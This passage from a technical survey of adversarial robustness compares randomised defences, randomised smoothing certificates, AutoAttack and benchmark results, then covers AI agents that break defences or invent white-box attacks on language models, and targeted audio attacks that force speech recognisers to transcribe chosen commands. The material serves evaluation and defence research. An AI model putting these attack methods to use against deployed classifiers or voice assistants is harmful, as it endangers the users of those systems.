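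They measure robustness as the share of correct answers that survive the attack. With a budget of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 for the added number, their formulas give:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random, before retraining | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random, after retraining | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
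| Random, retrained, with majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The third column shows a benefit that disappears as the classifier recovers its clean accuracy, and the last column, which counts all inputs, shows no benefit at any stage. The randomised classifier seems more robust only because it already misclassifies many of the vulnerable inputs before any attack. Gao and colleagues draw the same distinction, and say that adversarial training, although it also lowers accuracy, does not deliberately introduce errors in this way.

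Gao and colleagues' experiments on Imagenette matched the theory. With Gaussian noise of 0.3 or more, targeted attacks almost never worked on a model that had not learned to cope with the noise, but worked far more often after the model was fine-tuned to do so. They suggest randomising over independent parts of a problem, such as different kinds of sensor, so that a perturbation made for one part is useless against another.

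Another argument for randomness is that it makes attacks harder. Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, defeated three randomised defences with EOT and BPDA, but found that more randomness forced the attacker to use more steps or larger perturbations. They suggest that this may be enough where an attacker has to produce each adversarial sample in real time. The attacks on BaRT took almost a year of computing on NVIDIA's DGX machines, and its developers hoped that needing so much computation would deter attackers.

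Athalye and colleagues reject this argument because they don't consider a defence more robust if it takes ten seconds to break instead of one. They are surely right about white-box attackers, who can do the heavy computation offline on their own copy of the system. BaRT also seemed to take a lot of computation to break partly because the attack used was a bad one. The argument applies better to an attacker who can send only a few queries to somebody else's system.

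### Randomised discretisation

A few randomised defences come with proofs. *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization* (Zhang and Liang, 2019) adds Gaussian noise to every pixel, then replaces each pixel with the nearest of a few representative colours picked at random from the image. The result goes to an existing classifier. On ImageNet, the method uses five colours per image.

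Their proof starts from the noise alone. Adding noise turns the clean image into a cloud of possible images, and turns the attacked image into another cloud slightly to one side. If the clouds overlap enough, no classifier can treat them very differently, whatever its weights. For an image with $n$ colour values and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the clouds is at most

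$$D=\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Let $m$ be the probability of the correct class on a noisy clean image minus that of the most likely wrong class. An attack can lower this margin by at most $\sqrt{2D}$, so the correct class remains the most likely whenever $D<m^2/2$. The defender can then identify that class by running the defence many times and taking a majority vote. Replacing pixels with representative colours lowers the divergence $D$ further, because a pixel close to one of these colours usually becomes that colour with or without the attack.

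The guarantee is weak because of the factor $n$. The margin can't exceed 1, so with noise alone the guarantee requires $\varepsilon<\sigma/\sqrt n$. A 299-by-299 colour image has 268,203 values, so noise of 32 pixel levels covers an attack of only about 0.06 levels per value. Discretisation cut the divergence to about a third, but Zhang and Liang report that the ImageNet guarantee is still informative only below 0.1 pixel levels, which is too small a change for an image file to store.

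Their claim to beat adversarial training therefore rests on measured attacks. These are accuracies on 1,000 ImageNet images under untargeted PGD with ten steps, averaging 100 draws per step for the random defences:

| Defence | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30.7% | 9.8% | 2.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 57.3% | 29.9% | 11.4% |
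| Randomised discretisation | 56.0% | 46.0% | 29.4% |
| Adversarial training (one-step) | 18.4% | 10.7% | 5.8% |

As in Guo's comparison, the adversarially trained network was one of Tramèr's, trained on one-step attacks, and therefore weak. Zhang and Liang's defences made Mądry's PGD-trained network less robust when placed in front of it on MNIST. The attack on randomised discretisation also used very few steps: ten, whereas Sitawarin and colleagues needed more than a thousand against other random transformations. Sitawarin and colleagues also point out that this attack relied on approximate gradients. The 29.4% figure therefore probably overstates the defence's robustness, though discretisation did clearly better than noise alone under the same attack at the two larger budgets.

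### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee that cannot be improved without knowing more about the classifier. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and gives the class that the underlying network chooses most often. Suppose the most common class has probability at least $p_A$ and every other class has probability at most $p_B$. No perturbation with a Euclidean length below

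$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can then change the answer. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a distance along a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Since the answer can't change at all, the guarantee covers targeted and untargeted attacks alike, including ones that nobody has invented.

The reasoning is easiest to follow with two classes, A and B. The noisy copies form a round cloud centred on the input, and the network assigns a share $p_A$ of them to class A. The attacker changes the input, which moves the centre of the cloud. Of the networks that give class A this share, the worst for the defender has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's movement, with all of class B on the far side. This boundary lies $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from the original input. More than half of the cloud stays in class A until its centre reaches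 the boundary.

For example, take noise with $\sigma=0.5$ and suppose that the network chooses the correct class for 90% of noisy copies and one other class for the remaining 10%. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)=1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)=-1.28$,

$$R=\frac{0.5}{2}\,(1.28+1.28)=0.64.$$

An attacker within this radius could change a single colour value by 163 pixel steps, or all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 image by only about 0.4 of a step each.

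The defender has to estimate $p_A$ by sampling, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty. The number of samples also limits the radius. If the network assigns 1,000 noisy copies to the same class, the defender can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 at this noise level. With 100,000 copies in the same class, the radius is still only 1.91, and each copy needs its own pass through the network.

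Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing does not change a linear classifier's answers, so it does not make the model in the linear example more robust. It does let the defender measure the model's robustness, because the formula gives the exact distance to the boundary. That distance is 0.37, while shifting all 51 inputs by 0.1 has a Euclidean length of 0.71, so the attack still succeeds.

A nonlinear network can gain robustness if it classifies noisy images well. Cohen and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on noisy images and measured their *certified accuracy*, the share of images that the classifier gets right and for which it can guarantee that no change within the stated radius alters its prediction. The last column converts the radius into a change to every colour value of a 224-by-224 image.

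| Euclidean radius | Noise $\sigma$ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Equivalent change to every value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0.3 pixel steps |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% | 0.7 pixel steps |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% | 1.3 pixel steps |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% | 2.0 pixel steps |

Even the largest radius is smaller than the usual ImageNet budget of 4 pixel steps, and at the noise level that gives this radius, the classifier gets fewer than half of clean images right. The guarantee is much more useful against an attacker limited by Euclidean distance. It is also a different kind of evidence from an adversarially trained model's robust accuracy, which shows only that certain attacks failed.

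### Newer certificates

Most later work tries to make the underlying network better at classifying noisy images, because a higher $p_A$ gives a larger radius. One way to do this is adversarial training. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, recount that training on adversarial samples made against the smoothed classifier worked better than training on noise alone.

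Another way is to remove the noise before classification, which lets a defender certify an existing network without retraining it. As in DiffPure, a diffusion model cleans each noisy copy, but here it does so in a single step, before the vote. The guarantee still holds because the proof makes no assumptions about how the copies are processed after the noise is added. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) credits this approach with state-of-the-art results using off-the-shelf parts, but its own method varies the noise level between images.

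Hedayatnia and colleagues found a flaw in the cleaning step. The diffusion model estimates the noise and subtracts it, so any error in the estimate stays in the image. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the cleaned copies differed more from the originals as the noise increased, and the classifier had never trained on such images. To correct this, they use a procedure like PGD to search for the noise that causes the worst classification after cleaning, then train the classifier on the results. They report record certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This is a form of adversarial training that optimises the noise instead of the image, and it loses the advantage of not having to retrain the classifier.

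*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports the highest recent figures, using the $\ell_1$ norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes to all the values. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 86.1% at a radius of 0.5 and 81.0% at a radius of 3, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for an earlier method with the same kind of noise. A radius of 3 allows a total change of 765 pixel steps, an average of about a quarter of a step for each of an image's 3,072 values.

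The new method is also nearly ten times as fast, because it uses a linear approximation of the network around each input to calculate how noise affects the output. Cohen's guarantee depends on a lower bound for $p_A$ obtained by sampling the real network. An approximate value of $p_A$ supports the same guarantee only if the defender can also bound the approximation's error, so the increase from 29.2% to 81.0% may partly reflect a weaker standard of proof.

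## Testing the three defences under the same attack

The guarantees from randomised smoothing are too weak to cover the usual perturbation budgets, so comparing the three defences still requires running attacks. Many published figures are not comparable because the attacks used differed so much in strength. Researchers have often tested adversarial training with an attack suited to it, and input transformations with one that doesn't account for them. A fair comparison uses the same budget and gives the attacker full knowledge of every defence, so the attack code has to change for each defence.

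### The procedure

Athalye and colleagues recommended most of the following steps in 2018. AutoAttack came later.

1. State a claim that somebody could disprove. It should give the data, the distance measure, the budget, and what the attacker knows and wants. Publishing the code and the trained weights lets others check it.
2. Run AutoAttack, which needs no tuning, so a developer can't weaken it by choosing poor settings.
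3. Write an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with full knowledge of the finished defence. Against a transformation this usually involves BPDA, and against a random operation EOT. If the developer then changes the defence, the attack has to change too.
4. Add steps, restarts and random draws until accuracy stops falling.
5. Count a sample as lost if any of the attacks broke it.

The last step matters because attacks often succeed on different samples. Let $c_a(i)$ be 1 if the model classifies sample $i$ correctly under attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. For $N$ samples, the figure to report is

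$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_a c_a(i),\qquad\text{not}\qquad\min_a\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_a(i).$$

If one attack succeeds on the first half of the samples and another succeeds on the second half, the formula on the right gives 50% accuracy. An attacker who can run both reduces accuracy to 0%, which is what the formula on the left gives.

A targeted attack uses a loss for the target class, and its success rate is the share of samples for which the model outputs that class. The untargeted result limits this rate, because every successful targeted attack also makes the model err. If a model's true robust accuracy is 44%, no attacker can get their chosen class on more than 56% of samples.

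### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack because even researchers who tried to follow published advice on testing were getting it wrong. It consists of four attacks:

| Attack | Uses gradients | Targeted | Effort per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss | Yes | No | 100 steps |
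| Auto-PGD with DLR loss | Yes | Yes | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
| FAB | Yes | Yes | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
| Square Attack | No | No | 5,000 queries |

Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that sets the step size automatically. It starts with steps of twice the budget, to explore the permitted range quickly. In a run of 100 steps, it checks whether to reduce the step size after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size and goes back to the best point so far if either fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not changed at that check.

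The DLR loss, short for difference of logits ratio, deals with a weakness of cross-entropy. Write $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ for the highest and third-highest logits. The untargeted form is

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

Suppose the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two classes have 8 and 2. The DLR loss is then $-2/8=-0.25$, and it becomes positive once a wrong class has the highest logit. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes neither the model's predictions nor the DLR loss. But the probability of the second class falls to about $e^{-200}$, which rounds to zero in single-precision arithmetic. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then vanishes, and PGD stops changing the input.

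Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that takes a sample across the boundary to the target class. The untargeted version must compute a gradient for every class at every step, which is impractical with 1,000 classes. The Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the model's output scores, so misleading gradients do not affect it.

AutoAttack's two targeted attacks aim in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, but any wrong answer counts as a success. Nine covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only a few of the 999 on ImageNet. Targeting helped Auto-PGD on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It lowered the accuracy under attack of Mądry's CIFAR-10 network from 46.03% to 44.28%. The largest drop, on another model, was from 48.41% to 35.93%.

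The four attacks fail on different models in the CIFAR-10 results below. The last three rows are defences by Atzmon et al., Pang et al. and Xiao et al.

| Model | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Atzmon | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Pang | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
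| Xiao | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

Pang's model has 0% robust accuracy, but a developer who ran only the first attack would have reported 89%. On Xiao's model, FAB failed on every sample, and the gradient-free attack reduced accuracy the most.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one model, and the difference was more than 10 points for 13 of them. The exception was a model by Qin's group, whose own test used 180 restarts of 200 steps each and came within 0.03 points of AutoAttack's result.

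For defences with random parts, Croce and Hein average 20 gradients at each step and use only untargeted losses. They leave out FAB because it stops at the decision boundary, where a new random draw can easily undo the attack. With these changes, AutoAttack lowered accuracy below the reported figure in all nine tests of randomised defences, and by more than 10 points in seven. The most robust of these defences had 45.56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

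AutoAttack is a minimum test, as Croce and Hein say themselves. Against DiffPure, for example, it did less damage than PGD. *Auto-ART* cites another attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. That attack deals with losses that have two terms, where the gradient of one term can outweigh that of the other and send the search in a poor direction.

### Signs of gradient masking

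A test can fail unnoticed because a defence that hides its gradients and one that works both produce high robust accuracy. Athalye and colleagues list five results that should not occur if the attack is working properly.

A one-step attack does more damage than an iterative one. The iterative attack could have taken the same step and stopped, so its weaker result means that it got stuck.

A white-box attacker can ignore what they know about the model, so a white-box attack should do at least as much damage as a black-box one. The paper that introduced thermometer encoding reports the opposite for a network that used the encoding and was also trained adversarially. The network's accuracy was 80% under the paper's white-box attack but 67% under a black-box attack that used adversarial samples made on a different network.

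An attack with no limit on how much it can change an image should succeed on every sample, because it could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. The Defense-GAN developers ran an unlimited attack that fooled their most vulnerable model on only 30% of samples and their strongest on fewer than 5%. Athalye and colleagues took this as evidence that the attack was not working properly.

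Random sampling finds adversarial samples that a gradient attack missed. They suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget.

A larger budget does not increase the success rate. It allows every change that a smaller budget does, so a flat curve suggests that the attack is not using the additional changes available.

The linear model with rounding, from the section on transformations, shows four of these signs. Its gradient is zero at the clean sample, so FGSM and PGD fail from that starting point even with an unlimited budget. An attack computed on the model without rounding succeeds against the rounded model at a budget of 0.1, and so does random search. If the search moves each input up or down by 0.1 with equal probability, the rounded model's score turns negative about once in 1,500 tries, so 100,000 tries would find about 65 adversarial samples.

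Gradients can be misleading even when none of these signs appear. Chenshuang Zhang's mixed network, for example, had a plausible accuracy under ten-step PGD, and only AutoAttack revealed the masking. *Auto-ART* checks how far an attack ends from a local maximum of the loss before running a longer test. It reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged had masked gradients, but that figure does not measure how many masked models passed the check.

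### Nine defences from 2018

Nine of the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Athalye and colleagues applied their methods to all nine, keeping to the perturbation budget that each paper had chosen.

| Defence | Type | Data | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Transformation | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
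| Guo's transformations | Transformation, partly random | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Transformation by a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Transformation by a generative model | MNIST | 55% |
| Random resizing and padding | Input randomisation | ImageNet | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomness inside the network | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detection | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
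| Mądry's method | Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The first seven defences relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of them completely and the other, Defense-GAN, partly. In slides on the same work, Carlini (2018) says of Mądry's method that they "were not able to break it at all".

The detector is an odd member of the list because its developers had told Athalye and colleagues that they did not intend it as a defence. It measures how a sample's distances to its neighbours are spread, which is supposed to differ for adversarial samples. Athalye and colleagues beat it without adapting their attack to it, using adversarial samples that an ordinary classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of these as clean, compared with 98% of unaltered samples.

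Both surviving defences are forms of adversarial training, but they differ greatly in robustness. Cascade adversarial training makes adversarial samples on one network with an iterative attack, then trains a second network on these and on samples from a one-step attack. At a budget of 0.015, about 4/255, it kept 15% accuracy, while Mądry's network kept over 70%. Cascade training survived because its developers had tested it with a strong attack and claimed only 16%. A defence could therefore survive this study without being robust, as long as its paper's claim was accurate.

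### Slow erosion and sudden collapse

Croce and Hein report that AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of Mądry's network to 44.04%, from an earlier figure of 47.04%. Both figures almost certainly describe the same network, because Mądry and colleagues published their trained models. In December 2017 they also released the weights of a previously secret network and opened a ranking of white-box attacks on their project page, *cifar10 challenge* (2017). The paper by Mądry's group gives slightly different figures, 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% under PGD, so the published network may come from a separate training run.

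Better attacks lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry's network by about three points. PixelDefend lost 37 points in a single study, and the accuracy of random resizing fell to zero. Mądry's network lost less because an ordinary PGD attack had already searched it well, so later attacks could only find the samples that PGD had narrowly missed. The original attacks on PixelDefend and random resizing had hardly searched for adversarial samples.

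The results of AutoAttack's individual attacks also suggest that further attacks would lower the accuracy of Mądry's network only slightly. The three gradient attacks use different losses and search methods, yet all left the network with an accuracy between 44.28% and 44.75%. However, because they are of the same general kind, they could all miss the same adversarial examples.

### A benchmark of sixteen models

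In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) compared the families of defence on one platform. They tested 14 defended and two undefended models, half on CIFAR-10 and half on ImageNet, against 15 attacks. Where a defence obscured the gradients, they attacked it with approximate or averaged ones.

The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 under untargeted attacks with perturbations of up to 8/255. The white-box attack is 20 steps of PGD without a random start. The query attack, NATTACK, uses only the model's output probabilities and is limited to 20,000 queries.

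| Defence | Family | Clean | White-box attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 92.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD training | Adversarial training | 87.3% | 48.3% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | Adversarial training | 84.9% | 56.8% | 55.8% |
| Convex outer polytope | Training with a proof | 66.3% | 34.3% | 33.1% |
| DeepDefense | Training with a penalty | 79.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| JPEG compression | Input transformation | 80.9% | 3.2% | 0.0% |
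| Random self-ensemble | Randomness and ensemble | 86.1% | 23.5% | 48.6% |
| Adaptive diversity promoting | Ensemble | 94.1% | 12.2% | 2.4% |

The two adversarially trained models have much higher robust accuracy than the other defences. They are also larger than the network used with JPEG compression, but size alone does not explain the gap, since large undefended networks also have 0% robust accuracy. DeepDefense and the random self-ensemble were designed to resist Euclidean attacks, so this test puts them at a disadvantage.

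The query attack did more damage than the white-box attack to several models, which is one of the warning signs. The gap is largest for the ensemble, at almost 10 points. Twenty steps were evidently too few, and the white-box column overstates the robustness of some defences. TRADES later scored 53.08% under AutoAttack, so the adversarially trained models also lose a little accuracy, but the top models stay in the same order.

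Dong and colleagues also ran targeted attacks, giving each image a randomly chosen wrong class, and published the results as curves of accuracy against budget. From all their results, they conclude that PGD-based adversarial training produced the most robust models. On ImageNet, the best model under untargeted white-box attack was Xie's feature denoising network, which also trains on PGD samples. One budget is not enough to rank the defences, because the order can change with the budget. Under white-box attack, TRADES was more accurate than ordinary PGD training at a budget of 0.05 but less accurate at 0.15.

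Randomisation did much better against attackers who could only send queries. Under two query attacks, the random self-ensemble kept 79.7% and 78.7% accuracy, compared with 65.5% and 61.1% for PGD training. These attacks estimate a gradient by comparing the model's outputs for slightly different inputs, and randomness in the outputs makes the comparison unreliable. Randomness hindered another query attack, NATTACK, less, and both the random self-ensemble and PGD training fell to 48.6% under it. The two randomised defences on ImageNet also had higher accuracy than the other models under most query attacks.

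### Combining defences

Since adversarial training changes the model and the other defences change the input, a defender could use both. The best-known evidence for combining them comes from a competition at NIPS 2017, in which teams submitted 107 defences and 156 attacks. The organisers ran the attacks against the defences on 5,000 secret images, with a maximum change per pixel value that ranged from 4 to 16 steps. They scored each defence by its average accuracy over all valid attacks.

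Xie's team added random resizing and padding in front of a network that Tramèr's group had trained with ensemble adversarial training. They averaged the predictions over 30 random patterns and flipped the image half the time. This defence came second with a score of 0.924, while the same network without the random steps scored 0.773. The winner scored 0.953 using a neural network trained to remove adversarial perturbations. The fourth-placed team smoothed each image with a median filter and passed it to several adversarially trained networks.

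The averages hide some very bad results. Kurakin and colleagues also computed each defence's accuracy under the single attack that hurt it most:

| Defence | Average score | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Learned denoiser (1st) | 0.953 | 11.8% |
| Random resizing with adversarial training (2nd) | 0.924 | 25.2% |
| Best worst-case result (24th) | 0.872 | 53.6% |
| Adversarial training alone (baseline) | 0.773 | 1.9% |

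Randomisation helped by this measure too, but the competition favoured it. The weights of the adversarially trained network were public, and the two best attacking teams both used it, among other networks, to build their untargeted attacks. In its own tests, one of those teams fooled this network on 87% of images, compared with 58% and 63% for two similar networks it had not used to build its attack. This baseline therefore faced something close to a white-box attack, whereas the attackers did not know the random steps and could not adapt to them.

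Few of the attacks had any success at producing a chosen class. The best untargeted attack fooled the defences 78% of the time, while the best targeted attack produced its chosen class 40% of the time. One team found that targeted attacks almost never transferred to a different network. They usually worked when the team had the network's weights, as a white-box attacker does, even if the network was adversarially trained.

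When the attacker knows the whole system, the benefit of combining defences mostly disappears. Athalye and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network was no more robust with PixelDefend in front of it. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training reduced robustness. Under BPDA, the network with both had 30% accuracy instead of the reported 80%, while adversarial training alone had about 50%.

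The two combinations failed differently because the transformations were applied at different stages. PixelDefend only processes the input to an already trained network, so an attacker who gets past PixelDefend faces a network that is as robust as it was before. Thermometer encoding was applied during training. Its discontinuities blocked ordinary gradients, so the developers generated their training samples with a special attack. That attack turned out to be weak, and the network learned to resist only that attack.

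The linear example behaves in the same way. Adversarial training without rounding leaves the strong weight at 2 and sets the weak weights to zero, which gives an attacked score of 0.4. Adding rounding afterwards changes nothing, because the attacked strong input of 0.2 is already a multiple of 0.1. If the rounding is in place from the start and the training attack uses the true gradient, which is zero, the attack returns the clean sample. The weak inputs round from 0.03 to 0, so training leaves their weights at 0.2. An attacker with BPDA then gets a score of −0.6, the same as without adversarial training. Using BPDA in training as well would bring the attacked score back to 0.4, the same as adversarial training without rounding.

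In other tests too, combining adversarial training with another defence tends to work less well than adversarial training alone, as Sitawarin's group found with random transformations. Croce and Hein tested a randomised CIFAR-10 defence by Yang and colleagues, which had 18.2% robust accuracy on its own and 26.3% with adversarial training. Mądry's network, which uses adversarial training without randomisation, does much better at the same perturbation budget.

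A defender who keeps the input transformation or randomisation secret may still benefit from it, as Xie's team did in the competition. Against a white-box attacker, combining such a step with adversarial training is worthwhile only if the combination is more robust than the same adversarially trained network alone under an attack on the whole system. If the transformation is applied during training, the attack that generates the training examples must also overcome it.

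### AI agents as attackers

Writing an adaptive attack takes expert work, which is one reason weak defences go unchallenged for years. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measured how well AI agents can do it alone. The strongest combination of agents broke 37% of real defence implementations and 87% of simplified ones. Claude Opus 4, the best single model named in the paper, broke 30% and 79%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, broke almost as many of the simplified defences (75%) but only 13% of the real ones.

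Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) describe the test in an earlier version of the paper. The agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the usual perturbation budget. The test includes 51 implementations taken from researchers' own code and 24 that Google rewrote as exercises for students. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images falls below half of its clean accuracy.

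That rule does not separate good defences from bad ones very well. AutoAttack leaves Mądry's network at 44.04%, just above half of its 87.14% clean accuracy, so it would count as unbroken. The free adversarial training model falls to 41.47%, just below half of its 86.11%, and would count as broken although its method works nearly as well. Even a perfect attacker might therefore score less than 100%.

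In the earlier version, the best agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form and obtained gradients for 22. It produced a working one-step attack on 13 and a working iterative attack on 11. Old code was a large obstacle, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of the TensorFlow library. Masked gradients were another large obstacle. For one operation that had no gradient, the agent invented one, the sum of the input pixels, which was useless for finding adversarial samples. When a gradient existed but pointed the wrong way, the agents never found the right fix.

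These failures have more to do with programming than with the strength of the defences, so surviving an agent's attack in 2025 is only weak evidence that a defence is strong. Agents have become much better at programming since then, and the 37% probably understates what current ones can do. They can also invent attacks. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues had a coding agent develop new white-box attacks on language models that clearly outperformed all existing methods.

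The earlier agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence to run, so a developer can afford to have an agent attack a new defence before publishing it. Any successful attack is worth taking seriously, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that the defence works until a person has checked that the agent's gradients were correct.

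## The same comparison in speech, multimodal and language models

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from image classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. Speech recognisers and language models produce whole sentences, so a targeted attacker can choose from a practically unlimited number of wrong answers. Randomised defences that vote over several outputs are also harder to apply to sentences than to labels.

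### Forcing a transcription

DeepSpeech 2, a common test case for attacks on speech recognition, cuts a recording into short frames. For each frame it assigns a probability to every letter and to a blank. To get the text, it merges repeated letters and removes the blanks. Many labellings of the frames lead to the same text, so the probability of a text $\tau$ is a sum over all of them:

$$P(\tau\mid x)=\sum_{a\to\tau}\;\prod_{j}p_j(a_j\mid x).$$

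Here $a$ is a labelling that reduces to $\tau$, and $p_j(a_j\mid x)$ is the probability of its label for frame $j$. Carlini and Wagner extended their image attack to speech in 2018. As Olivier and Raj (2021) describe it in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, the attack looks for added noise $\delta$ that minimises

$$-\log P(\tau\mid x+\delta)+\lambda\lVert\delta\rVert_2,$$

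and keeps adjusting $\lambda$ to find the quietest noise that makes the model output the chosen phrase.

Making a speech recogniser output a chosen phrase is harder than disrupting its transcription, because every letter has to be right. If the target is "browse to evil dot com" and each of its 22 characters has an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole phrase comes out right only 32% of the time. An attacker who just wants to make the transcription useless can do it with any few wrong words. Olivier and Raj say that targeted attacks therefore typically need slightly larger changes to the audio.

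Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, ran seven steps of PGD towards random phrases. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of words that must be changed, added or deleted to correct the transcription, divided by the number of words in the correct text. It can exceed 100%. With a budget of 0.01, where 1 is the loudest possible sound, the error rate of an undefended DeepSpeech 2 rose from 10.9% to 97.5%. The error rate measured against the attacker's phrase stayed close to 100%, so the attack ruined the transcription but did not bring it close to the target phrase. A longer attack on the same model reduced the error rate against the target to 5.1%.

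A thorough search can make up for the harder goal. Olivier and Raj measured noise by the signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\mathrm{SNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{\lVert x\rVert_2}{\lVert\delta\rVert_2},$$

in decibels, where a higher number means quieter noise and a drop of 20 means ten times as much of it. The targeted attack succeeded on an undefended model at 27 dB. Untargeted PGD needed slightly more noise, 25 dB, to reach a 100% error rate. But PGD took only 50 steps and did not try to minimise the noise, and getting every word wrong is a high standard for disruption.

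### Smoothing speech recognition

Randomised smoothing relies on a majority vote, which works poorly for sentences. Olivier and Raj found that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically gave 100 different transcriptions, so there was no majority. They therefore vote on individual words, using a program called ROVER that lines up 16 transcriptions by the time each word occurs and keeps the most common word at each position.

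The recogniser also has to work on noisy speech. At a standard deviation of 0.02, DeepSpeech 2 had a word error rate of 63% with a single noisy copy and 50% with the word vote. Adding fine-tuning on noisy speech reduced the rate to 12%. For users who cannot retrain the model, Olivier and Raj offer a version that filters out noise before transcription, which had an error rate of 26%.

They attacked both versions with full knowledge of the defence, averaging gradients over 16 noise draws and treating the filter as the identity. The targeted attack has no fixed budget, so it nearly always produces something close to its target phrase, and the useful measure is how much noise it has to add. The last column converts the decibels into a ratio.

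| Defence | Word error rate, no attack | Noise needed (SNR) | Noise relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 27 dB | 1 |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 16 dB | 3.5 |
| Smoothing 0.01, trained | 11% | 14 dB | 4.5 |
| Smoothing 0.01, off the shelf | 17% | 10 dB | 7.1 |
| Smoothing 0.02, trained | 14% | 8 dB | 8.9 |
| Smoothing 0.02, off the shelf | 31% | 5 dB | 12.6 |

People usually find noise hard to notice when the signal-to-noise ratio is above 20 to 25 dB, so all of these defences make the attack audible. That helps if someone is listening, but a voice assistant in an empty room would still carry out the command. A stronger attack might also need less noise, since 16 draws per step is few for a defence this random.

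Suppose that, with probability at least $p>0.5$, the transcription of a noisy copy has a word error rate below $k$ compared with some sentence. Olivier and Raj also prove that this still holds with probability above one half after any change to the input with a Euclidean length below $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. An attacker within that radius therefore cannot make most noisy copies transcribe to a phrase with a word error rate of $k$ or more compared with the sentence.

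The radius is tiny, as it was for images. With $\sigma=0.02$ and $p=0.9$, it is 0.026. That is about two steps per sample on the 16-bit scale (±32,768) when spread evenly over a ten-second recording of 160,000 samples. Computing the guarantee also takes thousands of passes through the recogniser, which Olivier and Raj consider impractical for large models.

### Rebuilding the sound

Żelasko and colleagues put a vocoder in front of a DeepSpeech 2 model trained on noisy speech. The vocoder discards the waveform and generates a new one from a Mel spectrogram, a compressed description of the sound that records how loud each frequency band is over time. The bands are spaced to roughly match human hearing.

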